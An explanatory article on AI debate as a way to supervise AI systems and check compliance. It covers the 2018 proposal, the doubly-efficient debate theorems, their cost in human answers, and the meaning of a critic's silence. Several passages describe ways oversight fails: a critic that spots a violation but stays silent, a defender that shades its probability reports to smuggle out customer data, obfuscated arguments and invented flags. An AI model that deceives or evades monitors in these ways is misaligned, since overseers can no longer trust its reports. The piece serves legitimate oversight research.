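# Can an AI debate protocol prove compliance, or only flag suspected violations?

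## AI debate and two ways to read its verdict

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge picks the winner. Researchers proposed it mainly as a way to train models, because a model that loses whenever an opponent exposes its mistakes should learn to give answers that survive scrutiny. Some have since suggested using debate to check whether an AI system, or the people running one, kept to a rule. The models then argue over a compliance claim, the statement that a given record satisfies a given rule. If no objection stands at the end of the debate, one reader may take the verdict as proof that nobody broke the rule, while another may conclude only that the debate flagged no violation.

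### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI models. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, so neither gains by letting an error pass. In a dispute about compliance, one model, the defender, makes the claim and argues for it, while the other, the critic, looks for a flaw.

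Irving and colleagues first illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska, and the other recommends Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge sees a single line of argument, in which each debater had good reason to pick their best point, rather than the full list of considerations about beaches, prices and the weather in February. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and so learns something about who played better.

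The method depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question, and it reports one small test. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. With the debate, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games, or 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit. Honesty had an advantage, but even under the stricter rules the liar won about one game in nine, although neither debater could fake a pixel.

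A second game, for human players, is more relevant to how to interpret a debater's silence. Each debater may say anything about a photograph that the judge cannot see, but may show the judge only one actual pixel during the debate. If one debater claims that a certain pixel is green and it isn't, the opponent can win immediately by revealing it, so an opponent who declines to reveal it has in effect conceded the claim. Silence is informative here because the opponent can see the pixel's true color, has a decisive move available and wants to win. If any of these conditions fails, silence is much weaker evidence.

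### How a weak judge can test a strong claim

Irving and colleagues use the counting of primes to illustrate the power of a limited judge. In a small version of their example, the defender claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a thousand.

The judge asks the defender to split the total, and the defender answers that 97 of the primes lie below 512 and 76 lie above. These add up to 173, so the judge finds no error yet. But if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the critic, who has counted the primes, points to the upper half. The defender splits that range in turn, the critic points again, and after ten halvings the range holds one number, say 1,001, which the defender must call prime. The judge tests it, finds that it equals 7 times 143, and rejects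 the claim. A defender who had told the truth from the start could have given an accurate figure for every range.

The judge only had to do some addition and one primality test. For a range of 2^100 numbers, the debate would need only a hundred halvings. Without the critic, a judge who tested one number at random would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false entry. The debate does better because the critic knows where to look. If the critic had pointed to the wrong half or noticed nothing, the judge would have been left with a wrong total and no sign that it was wrong.

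The general result concerns efficient judges, meaning algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single model supplies answers for the judge to check, the two can solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If two models debate for polynomially many rounds and both play optimally, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Their proof allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and the version of the protocol that checks a long process step by step works only if each step has a fixed outcome.

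*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed both restrictions under further assumptions, with protocols in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. Two of its terms are needed to discuss compliance. An *oracle* answers questions, but nobody can look inside it. It stands for human judgement and for outside data such as search results or sensor readings. The paper's motivating example is drafting a contract, where correctness depends on how people would interpret the words, and no program can settle that by definition. A *transcript* is the full step-by-step record of the work under examination. For a language model carrying out written instructions, it is the text the model produced.

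Two numbers, *c* and *s*, then describe how reliable the judge is. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true and the defender plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at least *c*, whatever the critic does. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false and the critic plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at most *s*, whatever the defender does. The definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it. Playing honestly means following the strategy that the protocol lays down, and the opponent may have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game nothing is random, so *c* is 1 and *s* is 0. Where human answers vary, repetition helps. With *c* at two thirds and *s* at one third, the majority verdict of 101 independent runs is wrong less than once in a thousand. The runs are not independent if the judge has a fixed misconception, because it will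 affect every run.

The condition "and the critic plays honestly" makes debate's soundness guarantee weaker than that of a classical interactive proof, which has only one prover and bounds the error whatever that prover does. Classical proofs are powerful for problems with exact mathematical definitions. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about them fail once the computation may consult a black box, and a rule that calls for human judgement requires one. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again, but soundness then depends on one of the two doing its job.

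### Three grades of assurance

People use the word "verified" for assurances of very different strength, and a debate verdict could in principle belong to any of three grades.

The strongest kind of proof is a deductive one that a machine has checked. Every line follows from the premises or from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a small program confirms each one, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. The conclusion has no error rate, but the statement proved may not express what people meant, or may rest on premises that do not hold in the world. Brown-Cohen and colleagues produced a proof of this kind, in the proof-checking language Lean, for their main theorem on variable human judgement. Their proof is about the protocol, and it does not make the verdict of a particular debate certain, because that verdict also depends on whether the actual debaters and judge behave as the theorem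 assumes.

An interactive proof with a bounded error probability is weaker than one that rules out error, because the judge can still accept a false claim. But the bound applies to each false claim separately, including one that an adversary designed to fool the judge. The error probability comes from the random choices and variable answers during the procedure, not from which cases happen to come up.

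An anomaly signal, such as a spam filter or fraud alert provides, is described by two measured rates. The detection rate is the share of real violations it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant records it flags. Both are averages over a set of test cases, and they apply to new cases only as far as those resemble the test cases. An agent that has learned which violations go unnoticed will not produce similar cases. The chance that an unflagged record is clean also depends on how common violations are. For example, a hypothetical critic might have a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If ten of 1,000 records contain a violation, it misses one among roughly 940 unflagged records. If 200 contain a violation, it misses 20 among 780, and an unflagged record is about 24 times as likely to contain one.

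### One log and one rule

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its customer accounts, and the agent leaves a log of 1,000 steps: database queries, emails, and file transfers. The only rule is that no step may send customer data outside the company. The compliance claim is that none of the 1,000 steps did.

For a deductive proof, someone would have to write the rule as code, defining which fields count as customer data and which addresses count as outside. A program would then test all 1,000 entries. The proof would be only as good as those definitions, which determine, for example, whether paraphrasing a client's complaint in an email to a supplier is a breach. The company would also need reason to believe that the log records everything the agent sent.

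For an interactive proof, the defender would commit to an account of what each step sent out, to whom, and why none of it was customer data. The critic could challenge any entry, and the judge would examine that entry, asking a person where the rule calls for judgement. The company would end up with a conditional statement: if the log had contained a violation and the critic was honest, the judge would have accepted the claim with probability at most *s*. For debates about material too large for the judge to read, Irving and colleagues also require that debaters be unable to fake the parts they reveal. Here, that means the judge has to see the real log entry and not a debater's description of it.

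A flag is simpler because the judge can check it. Suppose the critic reports that step 612 uploaded a spreadsheet of clients' phone numbers to an outside file-sharing site. Until somebody looks, this is a suspicion, and the critic's false-alarm rate is a fair guide to how seriously to take it. Once the judge has opened step 612 and found the spreadsheet, the company knows that the agent broke the rule, and the critic's track record no longer matters. When the critic flags nothing, the judge has no particular step to check. Checking a single step can refute the compliance claim but can't establish it, so how strongly the absence of a flag supports compliance depends on how reliably the critic finds and reports violations.

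Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a use of debate that has the same structure but a far larger scale. According to *Debate*, a section of an online textbook that cites a 2024 text of his, a debate could settle whether a data centre's logs rule out a large unauthorised training run. Ruling one out would take something like proof that no part of the logs conceals such a run and that the logs cover all the machines. *Debate* also argues that debate need not be perfect to help detect catastrophic risks, so long as it brings out accurate concerns more often than not. That is a standard for an alarm, and a critic could easily meet it and still be no use for ruling anything out.

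Bowman's own account leans towards proof. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described debate as "a sort of last resort" for verifying safety, with a small group of heavily trained human judges. A judge should reach a confident verdict only on a fully satisfactory case, which he expects will often be "pretty close to a proof", and may otherwise leave the question open. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes the research agenda he drafted with Tamera Lanham of Anthropic, which allows a debate to end undecided so that the judge need not rule when neither side has made a clear case. This moves much of the burden from the critic to the judge, who has to check the evidence and the logic personally. It is expensive, and Bowman concedes that it fails where even the simplest sound argument is too complex for any human judge. A person could read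 1,000 steps in a few days, but nobody could read a data centre's logs. Even careful judges made mistakes in the early trials he reported, which used human debaters and questions about long stories. They confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

The theorems on doubly-efficient debate give a bounded-error guarantee. A deployed system would report something weaker, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that, after training, users trust the defender's output unless the critic points out a flaw. Applying the theorems to that report requires assumptions about how well training works. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, warned that debate is not guaranteed to arrive at optimal play or correct statements. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists what else is needed for debate to provide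 the right training signal: assurance that training explores enough of the debaters' possible strategies, a remedy for false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, and good human input. Even then, it limits its conclusion about the trained system to low-stakes settings. The company with its 1,000 steps needs to know which of the three grades a debate verdict reaches, and what must be true of the defender, the critic, the judge and the log for it to reach that grade.

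## The doubly-efficient protocol and what its theorems prove

A debate verdict can amount to a proof with bounded error only if a theorem establishes the bound. The paper on doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 contains five such theorems. Each one limits how often a short debate ends in a different answer from a long procedure that people could in principle have checked line by line.

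### What the definition requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the long procedure *M*. It can be a program or a set of written instructions, and some of its steps ask the oracle a yes-or-no question. A claim counts as true if *M* would output yes with a real human answering every such question. For the company with its 1,000-step log, *M* might go through the entries in order, ask whether each one sent customer data outside the company, and output yes if none did.

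The theorems are therefore about what a complete human review would conclude. If the agent sent an email that the log omits, or if every reviewer would misread the same entry, *M* gives the wrong answer and even a flawless debate will reproduce it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from the team behind the paper, applies the same standard to training, saying that debate should give models the incentives that unlimited human judgement would give them.

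A debate protocol consists of three algorithms: an honest defender *A*, an honest critic *B* and a judge *V*. Its efficiency depends on the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time, and *q*, the number of oracle queries the judge makes. Completeness *c* and soundness *s* again describe its reliability. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least *c* if *A* defends it, and a false claim with probability at most *s* if *B* criticises it.

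The designers fix *A* and *B* in advance, and each must succeed against every possible opponent, including one that knows the honest strategy and has unlimited computing time. A guarantee that some winning reply exists for each dishonest opponent would be much weaker, because the honest side might then need a new strategy for each opponent and have no practical way to find it.

"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge must run efficiently. The honest debater's time may grow at most polynomially with the size of the question. The judge's time should grow at most linearly with that size and with the length of a single oracle question, and the number of human answers should grow more slowly than that, ideally not at all. The 2018 theory put no such limit on the debaters, so, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, it allowed protocols in which an honest model could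 win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real model can do.

Debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would answer, which takes no human time, but each query by the judge requires asking a real person. The theorems assume that an honest debater can predict human answers very accurately on any question, though not that debaters report their predictions truthfully. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that real models may not predict this accurately, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

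Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The doubly-efficient theorems don't require equal ability. An honest debater that can carry out *M* itself and predict the human answers wins even against a far more powerful opponent. But the theorems still require a truthful debater, and none of them shows that a given model will be one.

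### Naming one wrong step

Theorem 5.3 covers the case where the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Its protocol has three moves:

1. The defender writes out the full transcript of *M*, with a result at every step and a final yes.
2. The critic names one step that it alleges is wrong, together with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only that step and those entries. If the step calls for human judgement, the judge asks one question. The judge accepts the claim if the step is right and rejects it if the step is wrong.

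Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a debate with *cross-examination*, meaning that the players can question separate copies of a debater. These copies cannot communicate, so they cannot coordinate their lies. With a language model, the simplest way to get a separate copy is to delete the earlier messages from its context. Cross-examination also means that the judge does not have to read the whole transcript, and the protocol above needs it only for this purpose.

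If the claim is true, the honest defender runs *M* and records each step correctly, so the judge accepts whichever step the critic names. If the claim is false, the true transcript ends in no and the defender's ends in yes, so there is a first step at which they differ. All the earlier entries match the true transcript, so this step starts from correct entries but has the wrong result. The honest critic, who has also run *M*, names this step, and the judge rejects. Hence *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, each honest debater runs the procedure once, and the judge asks at most one human question, however long the transcript is.

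The critic in this protocol must name a step, and the judge always checks it. A critic that raises a false alarm loses, so false alarms cannot harm an honest defender.

In the company's case, the defender would write 1,000 answers, each followed by a running verdict on the log so far, for 2,000 lines in total. Suppose again that step 612 uploaded the clients' phone numbers. A dishonest defender may claim that step 612 sent no customer data. The critic then points to that line, and the judge opens the log entry and asks a person about it. Or the defender may admit the upload but leave the running verdict at "no violation so far". The critic then points to the verdict, and the judge sees the mistake by comparing adjacent lines, without asking anybody.

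So the judge needs at most one human answer instead of 1,000. The critic does far more work because it has to assess every entry to find the bad one.

The saving shrinks when a step makes sense only in context. The entry for step 612 might show only the upload of a file called "report", which the agent had filled from the customer database at step 87. The question for the human reviewer must then include both entries. In Theorem 5.3, the judge's running time grows with the length of the oracle question. If understanding one entry requires reading half the log, the judge's single question must include that half.

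### Halving the transcript

Theorem 5.1 reaches a similar result without cross-examination, using the method of the prime-counting game. The defender states what *M*'s memory contains halfway through the run. If the claim is false, either the first half does not lead to that state or the second half does not lead from it to the claimed ending. The critic says which half is wrong, the defender states the midpoint of that half, and they continue until a single step is left for the judge to check. A run of 1,000 steps takes ten rounds. An honest critic has to rerun the disputed stretch each round, but the stretch halves each time, so the critic's total work stays proportional to the length of the original run.

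The judge has to read a snapshot of *M*'s memory in every round, so the judge's workload depends on how much *M* must store. When checking the log, *M* stores only its place in the list and the running verdict, so the snapshots are tiny. If *M* were drafting a long contract, it would have to store the whole draft, and the judge would have to read a copy of it every round.

Both protocols need the critic. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover can work for every computation that consults an oracle. If the final answer depends on every oracle reply being right, a judge without a critic must check every reply. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough when changing a small fraction of the replies would not change the answer, because the judge can then check a random sample. The company's rule does not have that property,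 since one leak among 1,000 steps changes the verdict. A random check of 100 entries would miss that leak nine times in ten.

### When human answers vary

People often disagree about the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with an oracle that answers each query as a randomly chosen person would. If three quarters of people would regard a paraphrased complaint as customer data, the oracle answers yes with probability 0.75.

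The protocol that names one wrong step breaks down here, because *M* no longer has a single correct transcript. A critic cannot prove that a "no" is wrong when one person in four would have given it, and a defender could record whichever answer was convenient at each step. Theorem 6.2 deals with this by having the debaters argue about probabilities. At each step of *M*:

1. The defender reports the probability that the answer is yes, given the transcript so far.
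2. The two debaters jointly produce a random number between 0 and 1, and the defender records yes if the number is no greater than the reported probability.
3. The critic may stop the debate if it thinks the defender has misreported the probability.

If the critic stops the debate, the judge puts the disputed question to many people and compares the share who say yes with the defender's figure. The defender wins the whole debate if the two are close enough and loses otherwise. If the critic never stops the debate, the judge accepts whatever answer the transcript ends with.

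The joint random number prevents the defender from reporting a fair probability and then choosing the outcome. Each side contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds them and keeps the fractional part. If the contributions are 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.17. That is below a reported probability of 0.75, so the defender must record yes. Separate copies of the debaters supply the numbers, so neither side can choose its number based on the other's, and the result is evenly distributed as long as at least one contribution is random.

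Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives the model a plan, *M*: search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so that step consults the oracle. Suppose the defender drops a study and reports a three-quarters probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if roughly three quarters of them see a clear flaw, whether or not the study really is flawed.

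### The condition on *K*

Small misreports can still add up over a long transcript. If the defender shades each of *T* probabilities by an amount of the order of 1/*T*, no single misreport stands out, but together they may change the final answer. Theorem 6.2 therefore applies only to procedures whose outcome does not react too strongly to small changes in human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure that reaction with a number *K*. A procedure is *K-Lipschitz* if replacing the real population with any other changes the probability of a final yes by less than *K* times the largest change in the probability of any individual answer:

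|P(*M* ends in yes with oracle *O*) − P(*M* ends in yes with oracle *O′*)| < *K* · max |P(*O* answers yes) − P(*O′* answers yes)|

The maximum runs over all the questions that *M* could ask, and the condition has to hold for every input.

Their example contrasts two ways of combining many yes-or-no answers. The average barely changes if each answer becomes slightly more likely to be yes, so a procedure that estimates an average has a *K* of about 1. The XOR of the answers, which is yes when the number of yeses is odd, flips whenever a single answer flips. Suppose 1,000 people are certain to say no, so the XOR is certainly no. If each person becomes 0.1% likely to say yes, the XOR is yes about 43% of the time, so *K* must be at least 430. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a statistic this fragile is close to meaningless, since no survey could estimate the underlying opinions well enough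 to calculate it. An all-or-nothing rule like the company's is more like the XOR than the average, which limits how useful Theorem 6.2 is for it.

For procedures that meet the condition, Theorem 6.2 gives a completeness of 3/5 and a soundness of 2/5. Most of the 2/5 error bound comes from *M* itself. The theorem assumes only that *M*, run in full with human answers, is right at least two thirds of the time, so when the right answer is no, it may still output yes on up to a third of its runs. An honest critic stops the debate over any large misreport, and the limit on *K* ensures that the small ones it lets pass raise the chance of a wrong yes by at most 1/150. Sampling errors by the critic and the judge add at most 3/50, for a total of 2/5. If *M* were right 99% of the time, the debate would be wrong in at most 8% of cases by the same arithmetic, and repetition can reduce the error further.

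The varying answers must be independent draws, and the majority opinion they vary around must be sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some set of questions, for instance because most people share a misunderstanding of what counts as customer data.

The resources required grow as follows, where *T* is the number of steps in *M*, *S* is the size of its memory and *l* is the length of an oracle question. O(...) gives the rate of growth without constant multipliers.

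| Theorem | Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers | *c* and *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Halving, fixed answers | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) | 1 and 0 |
| 5.3 | One named step, fixed answers | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) | 1 and 0 |
| 6.2 | Reported probabilities, varying answers | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) | 3/5 and 2/5 |

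### How large the constant is

In Theorem 5.3, "O(1) human answers" means a single answer. In Theorem 6.2, O(*K*²) means that the number of answers does not grow with the length of the transcript, but the constant factor it omits is enormous. The protocol sets a precision parameter *d* = 150*K* and has the judge collect *r* = 192 · *d*² · ln 100 answers about the disputed step, which is about 20 million answers when *K* = 1 and about two billion when *K* = 10.

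The judge needs this many answers because it has to measure human opinion precisely. At *K* = 1, the defender's figure must be within 1/600 of the measured share. In the caffeine debate, a defender who reported 75% would win only if between about 74.8% and 75.2% of the raters saw the flaw. An ordinary opinion poll of a thousand people can easily be off by three percentage points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not optimise these constants. They use a general inequality that holds for any distribution of answers, whereas with a standard normal approximation, about two million answers would give the same 98% confidence. The Lean version of the theorem uses different constants, and they advise readers to trust those if in doubt. The protocol as printed therefore needs twenty million answers, but a more careful design would need fewer. Even two million is far more people than a company would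 ask about one log entry.

Running *M* in full, without debate, takes one human answer for each step that calls for judgement. With the printed constants and *K* = 1, debate saves human effort only if the procedure has more than about 20 million such steps. The human answers needed to settle one disputed entry in the 1,000-step log would be enough for the company to have the entire log reviewed nearly 20,000 times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, constants aside, the protocol brings a real saving only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps.

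The debaters face a similar demand. In the proof, an honest defender estimates each probability by simulating human answers, about 50 million per step for a 1,000-step procedure with *K* = 1. A language model might report a probability directly, but to match the proof it would have to come within a tenth of a percentage point of the true share of human opinion at essentially every step. Theorem 6.2 shows that the amount of human judgment a debate requires need not grow with the length of the work, but it doesn't show that this amount is practical at the lengths people care about today.

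### What the Lean proof certifies

The machine-checked Lean proof covers Theorem 6.2. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, the proof shows that the protocol is correct and counts each player's oracle queries, but not other computing time or memory. It defines the condition on *K* slightly differently, for a fixed input and a fixed population, which makes the theorem a little stronger.

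The protocol itself differs in one way in the Lean version, where the random number comes from outside as a fixed part of the rules. The Lean proof therefore does not cover how two debaters that distrust each other generate the number together. Only the pen-and-paper proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers that procedure.

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced the proof to other Lean users as "a fairly simple theorem" and called the paper "just a baby step". The announcement includes code for the protocol, which has three players, Alice, Bob and Vera. Alice is any function that takes the transcript so far and returns a probability. Bob is any function that accepts or rejects that probability, and Vera settles the dispute if Bob rejects. The theorem concerns particular honest versions of these functions, which draw samples from the oracle and compare averages.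 Nobody has proved that a trained language model computes or approximates any of these honest versions.

Irving's posted summary of the theorem gave both completeness and soundness as 3/5. He explained that these were probabilities of success and only needed to exceed one half. The paper measures soundness as the probability that a false claim survives, so a 3/5 chance that the honest critic defeats a false claim corresponds to a soundness of 2/5 in the paper.

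### When the defender proposes the solution

In the caffeine example the researcher supplied the plan. Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 cover the more common case where the researcher only asks the question, and the model must devise, justify and carry out a plan. The plan and its justification together form a *witness*, a piece of text that makes a true claim checkable. *M* then becomes the procedure for checking the witness, which consists of confirming that every part of the justification is clearly correct and executing the plan. The debate proceeds as before. It uses essentially the same resources and has the same values of *c* and *s* as in Theorem 5.3 for fixed answers and Theorem 6.2 for varying ones.

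The proof adds only the observation that a true claim has a valid witness, which the honest defender presents, while a false claim has no witness that reliably passes the check. So if the claim is false, the critic can win the debate that follows, whatever the defender presents.

The honest defender's time limit applies once it has the witness, and the theorems do not guarantee that the witness is easy to find. The company might ask the defender to explain, for every file that left the company, where the contents came from and why they included no customer data. A defender that could not reconstruct one file's history would lose the debate even if the file was harmless. The judge's rejection would show that the defender had failed to make its case, but the agent might still have followed the rule.

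Both theorems also require a written argument in which a person could judge every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the need to write out a complete and detailed justification in advance as a significant sacrifice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an extreme case. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that takes only a few steps, while a justification that people could follow would be as long as the training data. The honest defender's running time grows in proportion to the length of that justification, so a formally efficient protocol may still be impossible to run in practice. The defender could instead state its shortcuts and expand only those that the critic challenges, but this allows false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.

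### How little a judge needs to read

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), studies a different quantity, how much the judge must read. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages together, to be sure of the right answer when one debater plays honestly. The paper's model has no noise and no human oracle. The question is a fixed mathematical function of the input, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

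Their main upper bound applies to any function that a circuit can compute, where a circuit is a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's message, then the gate's two inputs and claimed output, which are one bit each. Naming one gate among *G* takes log₂ *G* bits, so the judge reads log₂ *G* + 3 bits in all. For a circuit with a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

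The company's log shows why the number can't fall much further. Suppose each of the 1,000 entries already carried a correct one-bit label, clean or not. A critic could give the number of a bad entry in ten bits and the judge could read its label, for a total of 11 bits. Any of the labels might decide the answer, so the judge must be able to reach each of them. Each bit the judge reads at most doubles the number of places it might look next, and nine bits are too few to reach 1,000 places. In general, if a function depends on all *n* bits of its input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge who picks positions at random and tolerates some error could save at most about three bits.

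They also prove that for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. They put the figure for a million-bit input at around 20, however hard the problem is. Twenty is the minimum for a function that depends on the whole input, and the upper bound would be 43 if the circuit's size were the square of the input's length.

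These figures and the 20 million human answers in Theorem 6.2 measure different things, so they do not conflict. Thirty-three bits are enough when every label is already correct and every gate has a definite output, whereas the 20 million answers are needed to find out what people think about one contested label. For a single circuit of a billion gates, an ordinary computer could play either debater, since it only has to evaluate the circuit, but the general result about all debatable problems uses the debaters' unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether so few bits still suffice when the debaters have realistic computing limits, and how the count changes when people answer some of the judge's questions.

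## What the critic's silence means after training

The theorems describe debates in which a judge can ask a person a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make people available during training, but not once the models are in use. Under their deployment rule, the two models still debate, but nobody consults a human, and the user trusts the defender's output unless the critic stops the debate or points out a flaw. For the company with the 1,000-step log, a clean result would mean that one model wrote "no violation" and another raised no objection.

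The rule makes it practical to run debate on every log. But completeness and soundness measure how likely a judge with access to human answers is to accept a claim, so they do not carry over directly to a debate without such a judge. The protocol in which the critic must name a step also does not allow silence, whereas in deployment the critic can stay silent and usually will if most logs are clean.

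### The missing premise

When human answers are fixed, it is a theorem that a critic following one specific honest strategy defeats every false claim. A trained critic may or may not follow that strategy, so its silence shows only that either the claim is true or the critic did not follow the strategy on this log. To conclude that the agent complied, the company needs the further premise that the critic followed it on this log, not just on most logs.

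The honest strategy requires the critic to find violations as well as report them. A critic departs from it by detecting the upload at step 612 and not reporting it, but also by skimming the log and sincerely concluding that nothing is wrong, or by reading every entry without recognising a paraphrased complaint as customer data. In all three cases, the company sees the same output as it would for a clean log.

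Designers of blockchain systems face the same ambiguity. In an "optimistic rollup", one party posts the result of a long computation, and the result stands unless another party challenges it in time. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, point out that the absence of a challenge can mean that a checker found the result correct or that it never checked. In their model, a checker pays a cost *C* to check, earns *R* for exposing a false result and loses *L* if one is accepted. Checking is worthwhile only if the probability of a false result is above *C*/(*R* + *L*), so checkers have less reason to check when false results are rare.

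A bigger reward does not solve this, because it deters cheating, and in equilibrium the checker looks less often when there is less cheating to find. Extra checkers do not help either. In one example, a cheater stands to gain a billion dollars and to lose a million if caught, and a lone checker looks 99.9% of the time. With twelve checkers, each looks only about 44% of the time, and the chance that at least one of them looks is still 99.9%.

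These checkers pay for their own computing, which a trained model does not. But training could create a similar pressure if it rewarded catches and penalised long answers. If one log in 1,000 contained a violation, reading the logs would be worthwhile only if the reward for a catch exceeded the total penalty for 1,000 full readings. Mamageishvili and Felten discuss two remedies that the company could copy. The system's designer can post false claims often enough to make checking worthwhile, or can require checkers, at unpredictable times, to publish a result that they could only know by doing the computation. Similarly, the company could plant known violations in some logs, and it could require the critic to write down, for each of the 1,000 entries, what was sent out and to whom. A person could then sample those statements, which they could not do if the critic stayed silent.

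Even an honest critic stays silent about some errors, because the protocol for varying human answers requires it to. With *K* = 1, it objects only if its estimate of a probability differs from the defender's by at least 1/300. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a defender can exploit this tolerance by shading its figures slightly, revealing information about a matter nobody asked it to address, and still win. The amount revealed rises with the square of the shading, until nothing is left to reveal, and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The critic's silence therefore covers only the claim under debate. If the company passed its debate transcripts to an outside auditor, a defender could in principle smuggle out customer data through its shaded figures while an honest critic said nothing.

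### Why only a flag can become proof

The company can check a flag on step 612 by reading that entry. If the critic flags nothing, the company would have to read all 1,000 entries to confirm that there was no violation, which is the work that debate was meant to save.

A flag doesn't prove a violation either until someone opens the entry. Under the deployment rule nobody checks the entry, so the critic no longer loses the debate for inventing a flag, and the company learns only that two models disagree.

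Invented flags are a practical problem. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find errors in mathematical proofs, at first by rewarding it for giving the same grades as human experts. The model could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low grade and making up the reason, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the grade, and made its score part of the reward. The average quality of the critiques, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the grades did not become more accurate. A critic can therefore be right that something is wrong and still misplace the error. If it flagged step 340 in a log whose leak was at step 612, a reviewer would find nothing there and dismiss a correct suspicion.

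To label new proofs automatically, Shao and colleagues also ran many independent checks on each one. A reported error counted only if most of the follow-up checks confirmed it, and a proof with no confirmed errors received the top grade. This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. This supports treating repeated silence as evidence of correctness, at least for proofs. But a written proof has to contain everything its conclusion depends on, so a reader can point to a gap as an error, whereas a log with a missing email can look complete.

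Human review can also go wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. If a defender convinced the reviewer that the file at step 612 was a routine report, a correct flag would be recorded as a false alarm.

### One debate and many debates

Suppose that the judge is present and that whichever debater has the truth on its side plays honestly. When human answers vary, the completeness of 3/5 and soundness of 2/5 guarantee that acceptance multiplies the odds of compliance by at least 1.5. A company that thought compliance 50% likely before the debate could move to 60%, and one that started at 90% could move to about 93%.

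Repeating the debate quickly strengthens this evidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value, the majority verdict of 231 independent debates is wrong less than 1% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. An exact calculation lowers the number of debates needed to about 133. Acceptance by the majority then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at least 99. If the critic stopped all 231 debates, the judge would need about 4.6 billion human answers, using the constants Brown-Cohen and colleagues published. The deployment rule avoids the need for these answers by omitting the judge, on whom the guarantee depends.

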